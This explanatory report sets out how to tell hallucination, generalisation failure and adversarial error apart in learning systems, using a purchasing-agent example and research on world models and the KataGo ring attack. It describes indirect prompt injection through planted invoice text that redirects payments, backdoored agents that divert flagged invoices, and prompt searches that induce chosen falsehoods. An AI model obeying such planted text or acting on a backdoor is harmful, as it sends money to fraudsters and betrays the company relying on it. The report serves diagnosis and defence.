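# Telling hallucination, generalisation failure and adversarial error apart in learned decision-making systems

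## What the three kinds of error are

Hallucination, generalisation failure and adversarial error are three labels for the mistakes of machine-learning systems. The best-known cases come from systems that only give answers: a chatbot cites a court ruling that does not exist, a medical classifier does badly on scans from a new hospital, or a few stickers make a camera system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. People now use the same labels for systems that choose actions, such as software agents, robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. With these systems, an investigator usually starts from a bad action and has to work back to its cause.

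### One wrong payment, three causes

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a purchasing agent, a program built on a large language model. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records and sends a payment order to the bank. One payment has the right amount and the right supplier's name but goes to the wrong account. This could have happened in at least three ways.

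- The invented number: the correct account number is in the records, and the agent has opened them. It fills in a different number anyway, one that appears neither in the records nor on the invoice.
- The misread invoice: the invoice is genuine, but the agent never met its layout in training. The agent takes the number from the wrong box on the page.
- The planted text: the layout is ordinary, but an outsider has slipped in a line announcing that the supplier has changed banks. The agent pays the account in that line.

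If the wrong digits were the same in each case, the bank would receive the same order, and nobody could tell from the payment alone which case had produced it.

The invented number closely resembles a real case. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent took payments through the app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had hallucinated. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of planted text, in which a note on an invoice led a banking assistant to select the wrong payee. The assistant then asked its user to confirm, and no money moved.

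### The parts of the system

A learned decision-maker works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, here the invoice, the open record and the task instructions. Its policy, the rule it learned in training, turns the observation into an action. The action changes the environment, which then returns feedback, such as a confirmation from the bank or, two weeks later, a complaint from an unpaid supplier.

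*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of this loop for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The world is in a state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o*, which depends on *s* but may not reveal all of it, and picks an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*.

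The gap between *s* and *o* matters for the purchasing agent because who owns a bank account is a fact about the state, and the agent sees only documents about it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the agent a belief state, which is its running internal picture of a world it cannot see directly. The agent forms a plan from its belief and its goal, turns the plan into an action, observes the result, stores it in memory and updates the belief. So the payment could have gone wrong because the agent misperceived the invoice, held a false belief, planned badly from a true one, or carried out a good plan badly.

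The policy comes from training data. For an agent like this one, that data is typically the enormous body of text from which the language model learned, and sometimes also a much smaller set of example tasks with correct answers. Training normally stops before deployment, but the invoices keep changing afterwards.

### What each label means

In this report, a hallucination is an output that states or presupposes something the system's evidence does not support, and presents it as if it were supported. The definition includes presupposing so that it covers actions. A payment order does not state that the supplier holds the account, but it presupposes it, and in the case of the invented number, nothing the agent had seen supported that. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that early definitions concerned single answers, but that for agents, hallucination concerns what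 a system does over many steps.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucinating agents, gives investigators a way to check for hallucination by asking whether an action is faithful to the task instructions, the interaction history and what the agent can currently observe. In one case, an agent had to message two users about their passwords. It failed to switch from the first user's chat window to the second's, and the screen showed this, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent the second user's information to the first. Zhang and colleagues count such actions as a subset of wrong actions, so an agent that opens the wrong page because it does not know the software has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) proposes a broader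 definition, which covers all three wrong payments.

A generalisation failure is a wrong decision made because what the system learned in training does not hold for the case at hand. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations the system meets in use and those in its training data. The correct number was clearly visible on the misread invoice, and a clerk would have found it.

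The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into covariate, label and concept shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, as with the new layout. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes. For example, more suppliers might bank abroad, so that foreign account numbers, once rare, become common. Concept shift is the worst for a payments agent, because the same input now calls for a different answer. If a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, an invoice that looks exactly as it did last month should now be paid to that company. Some gaps also exist from the start. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that developers may have few or no examples of a class because they were too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect.

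An adversarial error is one that someone deliberately caused by choosing or altering the input or the model. The vocabulary for such attacks comes largely from computer security, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that a deployed model misbehaves. Prompt injection exploits applications that join untrusted text to trusted instructions in a single prompt. It is indirect when the attacker works through a resource that the model reads, as with the planted text. An attacker can also interfere with training, which is called poisoning. One form of poisoning installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A purchasing agent with a backdoor might handle thousands of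 invoices correctly and divert only those that carry a certain mark.

Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. So whether an error is adversarial depends on where the input or the model came from. For example, if a supplier's bookkeeper mistypes the new account number in a genuine change-of-bank notice, the resulting error is not adversarial, but it would be if a fraudster had written the same line.

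Since each label answers its own question, one payment can earn more than one of them:

| | Did the agent's evidence support the account number? | Was the invoice unlike the training data? | Did someone set out to cause the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | No | No | No |
| Misread invoice | No: the number is on the page but belongs to something else | Yes | No |
| Planted text | Depends on whether text from an outsider counts as evidence | Not in its layout | Yes |

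The misread invoice already has an unfavourable answer in two columns. If a fraudster planted text in an invoice whose layout the agent had never seen, the answers might be unfavourable in all three.

### Familiar cases and unfamiliar ones

A wrong answer does not show that the case was unfamiliar, since every model makes some mistakes on the kind of input it trained on. Write *P* for the distribution of cases in training and *Q* for the distribution in use. The average error in use then splits into three parts:

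error on *Q* = (error on the training examples) + (error on fresh cases from *P* − error on the training examples) + (error on *Q* − error on fresh cases from *P*)

The middle term is the ordinary generalisation gap, which classical learning theory studies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the last term as the extra term that a shift creates. This term is zero if *Q* equals *P*, and it can be negative when the new cases are easier.

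*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) cites an earlier system that extracted fields from Spanish electricity bills without a language model. Its precision (the share of extracted values that were correct) was 91.86% on layouts from its training set and 67.20% on new layouts. About 8 in 100 extractions were therefore wrong on familiar layouts, and about 33 in 100 on new ones. If those 8 would have been wrong under any layout, roughly a quarter of the errors on new layouts were not caused by unfamiliarity. When an agent misreads an invoice that was new to it, unfamiliarity is a likely cause, but an investigator still has to check.

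Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on the system. Gómez and Sánchez gave two general-purpose language models worked examples from three layouts and tested them on three others. The models scored 97.61% and 96.11% on the F1 measure, which combines precision with the share of fields found. These scores are not strictly comparable with the older system's, because the measures differ, and all the invoices were synthetic. But a change of layout that greatly worsened the older system's performance seems to have had little effect on these models, perhaps because they had learned from so many other documents. Large general models do still make occasional unacceptable errors under shift, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

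Some hallucinations are ordinary errors in this sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted well to its training text should be expected to produce some plausible falsehoods, even if that text contains no errors. The simplest case is an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. These errors involve no shift or attacker. The purchasing agent's case is slightly different, because the right number was in its input and it did not need to remember anything. A second argument in the same paper may fit this case better. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on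 tests end up rewarding confident guesses.

### Why the label matters

Each cause needs a different fix. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty, so that models have less reason to guess. Anthropic suggested more careful prompts and better business tools for the shopkeeping agent's mistakes in general, including a tool to keep track of dealings with customers. A blunter fix for the invented number is to have ordinary software copy the account from the supplier's record, so that the language model never types it.

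None of this would help much with the misread invoice. Chakraborty and colleagues list the usual remedies for unfamiliar cases: retrain the model on more representative data, retune the controller, or add a detector that recognises unfamiliar situations before the system decides. They add that new situations will keep appearing regardless, and that retraining can make a model lose skills it had.

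Training on more invoices would not stop the planted text either, because the agent read that page correctly. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, covers nearly the same case, in which hidden text in an invoice replaces the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. Its remedies include wrapping the invoice in tags that mark it as untrusted, instructing the model to treat such content with suspicion, and requiring a person to confirm bank details.

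Human confirmation could stop all three payments if the person checks the number against an independent record, so it is a sensible first measure while the cause is unknown. But it does not fix the fault, and *A2AS* concedes that staff cannot be relied on to verify invoice details at scale.

### How to score a detector

Many of the tests for these errors rely on a detector, a program that gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a detector has scored nine past payments, of which auditors found four to be bad and five good:

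- bad payments: 90, 70, 60, 15
- good payments: 80, 50, 40, 20, 10

With the threshold at 55, the detector flags three of the four bad payments, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five good ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 12 catches the last bad payment but raises the false-alarm rate to 80%. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags every payment catches all the bad ones.

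Researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The example has four bad payments and five good ones, which make 20 pairs. The bad payment that scored 90 is above all five good ones, those that scored 70 and 60 are each above four, and the one that scored 15 is above only the good payment that scored 10. The bad payment therefore has the higher score in 14 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.70. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

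A detector with a respectable AUC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUC doesn't account for how rare bad cases are. Suppose the same detector, with its threshold at 55, screens 10,000 payments, of which 100 are bad. At the same rates, it catches 75 of the bad payments and raises 1,980 false alarms, so fewer than 4 in 100 alarms are real.

The meaning of a detector's AUC also depends on what the test's designers counted as bad. An out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, may have a near-perfect AUC for separating new invoice layouts from old ones, but that AUC measures only how well it separates layouts. The invented number went out on a familiar invoice, so nothing about the input would have led such a detector to flag it.

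## Whether the three are separate kinds of error

The answer depends first on what counts as a hallucination. For systems that act, the broadest definition in use comes from Chakraborty and colleagues. They found that researchers had written most existing definitions for question answering or image captions, and that these fitted plans and actions badly. Under their replacement, an output is a hallucination if it conflicts with constraints, departs from the desired behaviour or has nothing to do with the task, and yet could pass as plausible. The definition rests on four properties:

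- Compliance: the output meets hard constraints. A robot's next action must be physically possible, for example.
- Desirability: the output does well on softer goals, which a cost or reward measures, such as finishing a job in few steps.
- Relevancy: the output stays within a set of topics. A model that adds a song recommendation to a pasta recipe fails here.
- Plausibility: the form of the output resembles that of normal outputs.

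Developers choose how to measure each property and may leave some out. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent sets one hard constraint, that a supplier's money must go to an account the supplier owns. All three wrong payments break this constraint and look normal, so all three count as hallucinations. The survey's own examples are also mixed. In one, a driving assistant looks up petrol stations and lists one that has since closed, an error caused by a change in the world. Chakraborty and colleagues also list badly worded prompts among the causes of hallucination, and note that people can exploit this weakness by rewording a prompt until the model gives a false answer.

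This broad definition suits someone building an alarm, which should go off for any bad payment, but it is much less useful for diagnosis. An investigator who applies it learns that the output was bad and looked fine, which was already clear when the supplier complained. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, because hallucinations and ordinary mistakes in programs written by language models both show up as wrong code. They keep the word "hallucination" for output that is confident but unfounded.

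With a narrower definition, the question is open to debate, but much of the debate confuses a claim about causes with a claim about meaning. The claim about causes might be that hallucinations happen because of gaps in the training data. The claim about meaning is that a hallucination is, by definition, a failure on unfamiliar input. A single hallucination on familiar input refutes the claim about meaning, but the claim about causes could still be true of most cases.

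### Hallucination on familiar data

The best argument for treating hallucination as a separate kind of error is a theorem by Kalai and colleagues. It holds even when all the training text is true and the training and test questions come from the same distribution.

The proof turns a question about writing into a question about marking. Take all the plausible strings a model could produce, and split them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to *E*. Now set a quiz in which half the items are strings from the training distribution and half are random members of *E*, and the task is to say which are valid. The model can take this quiz without further training: count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives the string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

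error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The quiz-taker can make two kinds of mistake, and both are linked to false strings in the model's output. If it passes a tenth of the false strings, those strings together have more than a tenth of the model's probability, because each has more than 1/|*E*|. If it rejects a tenth of the true strings and the model is well calibrated, about a tenth of the model's output consists of strings below the threshold. Valid strings below the threshold can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, so the rest of that tenth must be false. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Ordinary training keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could lower its training loss by scaling those probabilities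 up or down.

For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If a person never appeared in the training text, the quiz-taker can do no better than chance, so its error rate is about one half and the bound on the model's error rate is close to 1.

How often will the model have to answer about such people? Alan Turing found a simple estimate: the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays, four of them Ann's, three Bob's and one each for Carl, Dina and Eve. Three of the ten are one-offs, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next question concerns someone new. Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with their reduction. With *s* as the share of one-offs among *N* training examples, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is, with at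 least 99% probability, no lower than

*s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The correction terms matter for small samples. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 18.9% for a billion training examples but only 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand, it falls below zero and is uninformative. For large samples the bound is nearly exact, since the same theorem describes a calibrated method with an error rate of at most about 20%.

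One could fairly object that a person who never appeared in training is hardly familiar. This shows that "generalisation failure" has two senses. Errors about unseen birthdays belong to the ordinary generalisation gap, but they are not failures under distribution shift, because the distribution of questions is the same as in training.

Other errors in the same paper don't depend on unseen facts. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK",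 the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues allow that shift may have contributed but think a poor model is the more likely cause. Of their examples, letter counting is the closest to the invented account number, because the right answer was in the input.

The theorem applies only to base models, which have had just the first stage of training, and later training often spoils their calibration. It also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in training,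 such as the details of published books and articles. Made-up references, probably the best-known hallucinations, therefore need some other explanation.

That earlier version of the bound also rests on strong assumptions, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. One is that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This fits birthdays better than bank accounts, because an international account number contains check digits calculated from its other digits, and a model that had learned the rule could reject most wrong numbers. The bound also weakens as the training text grows relative to the number of statements it leaves out, and eventually guarantees nothing without a further assumption about probabilities.

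Even so, hallucination is not simply failure under shift, because the trigram model hallucinates without any shift. Kalai and colleagues list shift as one of several causes of hallucination. Their example of shift is the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which may be rare in training text and lead some models to answer wrongly.

### Hallucination as a failure to generalise

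Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, takes the opposite position and reduces hallucination to the problem of generalisation. Xu treats a language model as a mapping from inputs to outputs, fitted to a finite set of examples. Many mappings fit the same examples but give different outputs elsewhere. Under what Xu calls the closed-world assumption, the future resembles the past, and more data can narrow the choice of mapping. In an open world, tasks and circumstances have no fixed limit, and no amount of past data guarantees that the next answer will be correct. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that has been fed at the same hour every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

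A system also cannot solve the problem by declining to answer whatever it has not memorised, because it ought to be able to infer some of those answers. For example, a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* ought to be able to work out 1 × 2. Xu argues that a second model trained to detect hallucinations has the same problem, because it will also meet cases unlike its training data.

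As an argument that learned systems will always make some errors, this is convincing. It is weaker as an argument that hallucination and generalisation failure are the same thing, and Xu's own categories show why. Xu distinguishes three sources of error:

- environmental change, as when a model names China's capital as Chang'an, which was once correct
- false memorisation, where the output contradicts something in the training data
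- false generalisation, where several patterns fit past experience and the model picks the wrong one

Xu counts false memorisation and false generalisation as hallucination but excludes errors caused by environmental change. A model that contradicts its own training data has failed to fit that data, and this can happen on familiar cases, so Xu's definition includes errors that involve no shift. It also excludes some errors that shift causes, such as giving an outdated capital, which is a textbook example of concept shift.

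Almost every input is new in some detail. If that were enough to make an error a failure to generalise, every error a learned system makes outside its training set would be one, and the label would no longer distinguish between errors. The purchasing agent's invented account number would count, because the agent had learned to copy account numbers from records and that habit failed on a new record. Such a broad definition also ignores how the system presents its answer. An agent that meets a strange invoice, can't find the account number and asks a clerk has failed to generalise, but it has not hallucinated.

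#### Evidence from world models

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, offer experiments rather than a general argument. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. Theirs predicts video and has 350 million parameters. Their dataset has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and Atari games. They trained the model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10.

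The model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and a decoder turns codes back into pictures. Hansen and Wang found three types of failure:

- Perceptual: the encoder and decoder redraw the scene wrongly before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the player and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a different maze from training.
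- Action-marginalised: the predicted future looks fine but hardly depends on the action. To test for this, they shuffle the actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- Scene-diverging: after several steps, the model predicts something physically impossible. In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

They also devised three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The round-trip signal decodes a predicted code into a picture, encodes the picture again and measures how much the code has changed. The model refines each prediction over several small steps, and flow instability measures how much the prediction still changes in the later ones. Seed variance measures how much repeated predictions disagree when they start from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion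 because busy scenes raise all three.

On about 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's rollouts, so higher signals went with poorer predictions. The signals' AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.89 for detecting ignored actions and from 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting diverging scenes.

These results are good for detection but are weaker evidence about the cause, because the signals measure how unsettled the model is, not how much relevant data it was trained on. Cruder measures of coverage did worse. The number of training frames for a task had AUCs of only 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes, barely better than guessing. But frame counts are a poor guide to coverage, since a thousand frames show most of what a swinging pendulum can do but not most of what can happen in a dungeon game. Distance from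 the nearest training examples had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.73. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 on diverging scenes, about as well as the new signals.

The better evidence comes from changing the data. The 20 tasks with the most footage supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang trained the model further with equal weight on every task, all three signals fell and the rollouts improved. On the 10 unseen tasks, the model's rollouts were at first 12.5 decibels worse, on a standard measure of image accuracy, than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task, using the round-trip signal to look for situations the model handled badly. After training on these, its rollouts were 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

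Decisions improved less. A planner that used the model to choose actions scored 0.276 on the unseen tasks before the new data and 0.325 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random actions scored 0.118. With trajectories from expert programs or from human players, it reached 0.362. With fifty trajectories of random actions, the rollouts became 2.7 decibels better than the still picture, but the planner's score fell to 0.228. Each score averages three episodes per task, so small differences may be noise. Still, a model can predict more accurately on average without predicting any better where a decision depends on it.

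Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their experiments support this as a causal claim about their own model. The claim is also partly true by definition, because they use "hallucination" for failures that occur when a stage has to extrapolate beyond its training data. They leave open whether the findings carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings.

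### Hallucinations as adversarial examples

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LLM Lies* that hallucinations are adversarial examples. They started with questions that a model answered correctly, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election. They wrote a false answer to each one and searched for a prompt that would make the model give it. The search went through the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the model's gradients to find replacements that made the false answer more likely.

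In one version, they changed only a few tokens, so that a person would still see roughly the original question. This produced the chosen falsehood on 92.31% of the questions with Vicuna-7B and 53.85% with LLaMA2-7B-chat. In the other version, they started from random tokens and ended with gibberish, which still produced the chosen falsehood 80.77% of the time with Vicuna and 30.77% with LLaMA2. Vicuna's output for one altered prompt gave September 2022 as the start of the Second World War. All four percentages are whole multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included as few as 26 questions.

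Yao and colleagues also prove that perturbing the input to an attention block, a basic component of these models, can produce any output. An attention block outputs a weighted average of values computed from the input tokens. If every token's internal representation is shifted until it equals that of the desired token, the average must equal that token's value, whatever the weights. But this perturbation replaces the entire input, so the theorem doesn't show that a small disguised change is enough, only that a model's output depends on its input.

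The experiments show that an attacker can cause a hallucination, but not that hallucinations in general are adversarial. A model can also hallucinate when nobody has searched for a prompt that would mislead it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in plain words for Adam Kalai's birthday, with a request to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

Yao and colleagues define a hallucination as any response that does not match reality, so every successful attack on a factual question automatically produces one. This definition makes equating hallucination with adversarial error look easier than it is. The more modest but sound observation is that these models would answer even gibberish fluently, when a sensible reply would have been that the question made no sense. An attacker can trigger this weakness deliberately, but a user can also trigger it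 by accident.

### Adversarial errors as failures to generalise

A more durable proposal is that adversarial errors are themselves failures of generalisation. Much of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced these errors to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help to predict the right label but are fragile and mean nothing to people. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier that relies on it will do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can fool it by adding the texture to a picture of a dog.

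In their central experiment, they made tiny alterations to images so that a classifier would mistake them for another category, labelled each image with that wrong category, and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, the labels would have looked wrong, yet the new classifier generalised to ordinary images with their ordinary labels. It must have learned from the alterations, so they contained patterns that also predict those categories in ordinary images.

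This complicates the claim that an adversarial error is a generalisation failure. The classifier generalised well from training images to other ordinary images, and its rule failed only on images where someone had separated the texture from the animal. The error is therefore a failure to generalise under a distribution shift that the attacker created.

Research on noisy images supports a similar conclusion. Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2019 that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images should also be expected to fail on small adversarial changes, because both expose the same flaw. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Adding random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each typically produces a copy about 388*σ* from the original, since 388 is the square root of 150,528. If the classifier gets 1% of such copies wrong, and the boundary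 between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the nearest error is only about 2.3*σ* from the original, some 170 times closer than the typical noisy copy. Random noise seldom moves an image far enough in the direction of that error to cross the boundary, but an attacker can compute the direction.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in 2020 that the word "failure" may be premature. If non-robust features predict the category, classifiers may be picking up real properties that people can't see, or the features may be artefacts of the way networks process images. Buckner held that researchers would need a theory of such artefacts to tell which. The question is serious for a scientist who wants to learn something new from a network's predictions, but it matters less for a system that has to act on human conventions. A car that drives past an altered stop sign has made an error whatever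 its classifier detected, because people decide what a stop sign means.

Later work also found limits to this explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people can recognise, and that others are quirks of the dataset. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some attacks don't use features of the data. They exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of model weights that a second model trained on the same data may not share.

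### The ring attack in Go

The board game Go provides a test case in which the system takes actions. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million. Human amateurs beat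 the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defence was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different network design from KataGo's. The table gives the share of games the attacker won, with the number of positions the defending program searched per move in brackets where specified.

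| Defending program | Attacks from before the defence | Attack trained against this program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | none | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
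| New program with a vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence worked against earlier attacks, but a newly trained attack then beat it. Most of the new attacks varied the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it, differences that people handle easily. Another attack didn't use a ring. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. KataGo's developers also trained it on examples of the newer attacks, but an attack using a larger ring still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games. Tseng and colleagues tested no later version, so their results don't settle how later ones would do.

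Generalisation failure describes the cause well. KataGo had not learned a general rule for ring-shaped groups, and training on extra examples helped mainly with similar rings. KataGo's developer had suspected its network design, which may judge groups by local patterns that don't extend to large rings, but the transformer's losses are evidence against that. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only equal copies of itself may stop exploring strange positions. KataGo might well make the same blunder if two friends happened to reach a ring position in an ordinary game and asked it for advice, which would be a generalisation failure with no adversary.

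But the table also shows something that an ordinary shift doesn't produce. Write error(*π*, *Q*) for the average error of a policy *π* on situations from a distribution *Q*. Under an ordinary shift, *Q* may differ from the training distribution, but it doesn't depend on the policy's weaknesses. Developers can collect examples from *Q*, retrain, and expect the error to fall. An attacker has a set *A* of possible strategies, each of which leads to its own distribution of situations *Q*ₐ, and picks the worst one for this particular policy:

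error under attack = max over *a* in *A* of error(*π*, *Q*ₐ)

Retraining on one *Q*ₐ lowers the error there, and the attacker moves to another. This is why an old attack's win rate is a poor guide to the next one's. It also explains how professional players could use KataGo for years without anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting these weaknesses. Retraining did have some effect, since the new attack on the May 2023 version needed more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original attack did. Wang and colleagues think that enough retraining might raise the computing power needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical.

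Other attacks don't fit the generalisation account even as a claim about causes. When a purchasing agent with a backdoor sees the trigger and diverts a payment, it is applying what it learned from the poisoned examples to a case like those examples, so there is no shift from the data that trained it. The planted text is less clear-cut. One could say that the agent failed to extend its training on instructions to instructions from strangers. But if it had learned to follow any instruction in its prompt, then it successfully generalised that rule to the planted text.

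### Shared causes, separate meanings

The proposed reductions fare differently as claims about causes and as claims about meaning:

| Proposal | As a claim about causes | As a claim about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination is generalisation failure | Well supported for Hansen and Wang's world model, and true of some language-model errors | Fails: the trigram model errs with no shift, and an agent that admits it is lost has not hallucinated |
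| Hallucinations are adversarial examples | True only where someone searched for the input | Fails: models invent birthdays in reply to plain questions |
| Adversarial errors are generalisation failures | Well supported for the ring attack and for many altered images | Fails: a backdoor needs no shift, and an ordinary shift needs no attacker |

KataGo's blunder could count as all three kinds of error. Someone set out to cause it, and the position was unlike those in its training. The 99% estimate was also a claim that the board did not support, although KataGo had the whole board as input. That meets this report's definition of hallucination, though few Go players would call it one.

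Asking only whether a case was unlike the training data does not distinguish a new kind of input, such as an invoice with a new layout, from a missing fact. When a model is asked an ordinary question about a person it never read about, only the fact is missing, and the question may look like thousands that the model answered correctly.

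## How acting in the world mixes the three

The purchasing agent's mistakes can affect its later decisions, whereas a system that only answers questions can get one wrong without making the next one harder. The agent's payments change the company's balance, its notes go into a memory that it will read next month, and the bank's reply becomes part of its next input. By the time a supplier complains, the agent may have made a dozen more mistakes, possibly of a different kind from the first.

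### Small errors that compound

Imitation learning shows the problem in its simplest form. A system learns from recordings of an expert, such as a driver steering around a track, to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. Its developers test it on similar recordings and find that it picks a wrong action at some small rate *ε*. But the recordings contain only situations that an expert gets into. When the system steers, one wrong turn can put the car at the edge of the track, where the expert never drove, and the system's error rate there may be far higher than *ε*.

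Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If *J*(*π*) is the expected total cost of the learned policy and *J*(*π*\*) that of the expert, then

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

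Suppose the expert makes no mistakes, the learner's error rate is 0.001 and the task lasts 100 steps. If errors did not compound, the learner would take 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong actions per task on average. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10.

A policy can do that badly because *ε* is an average over the whole task, so all the error could be in the first step. The system could have a 10% chance of a wrong first move and make no further errors as long as it stays on the expert's path. If it never recovers from a wrong first move, it gets all 100 steps wrong in a tenth of its runs, an average of 10 wrong steps per run. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, and the system again never recovers, the average is about 4.9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

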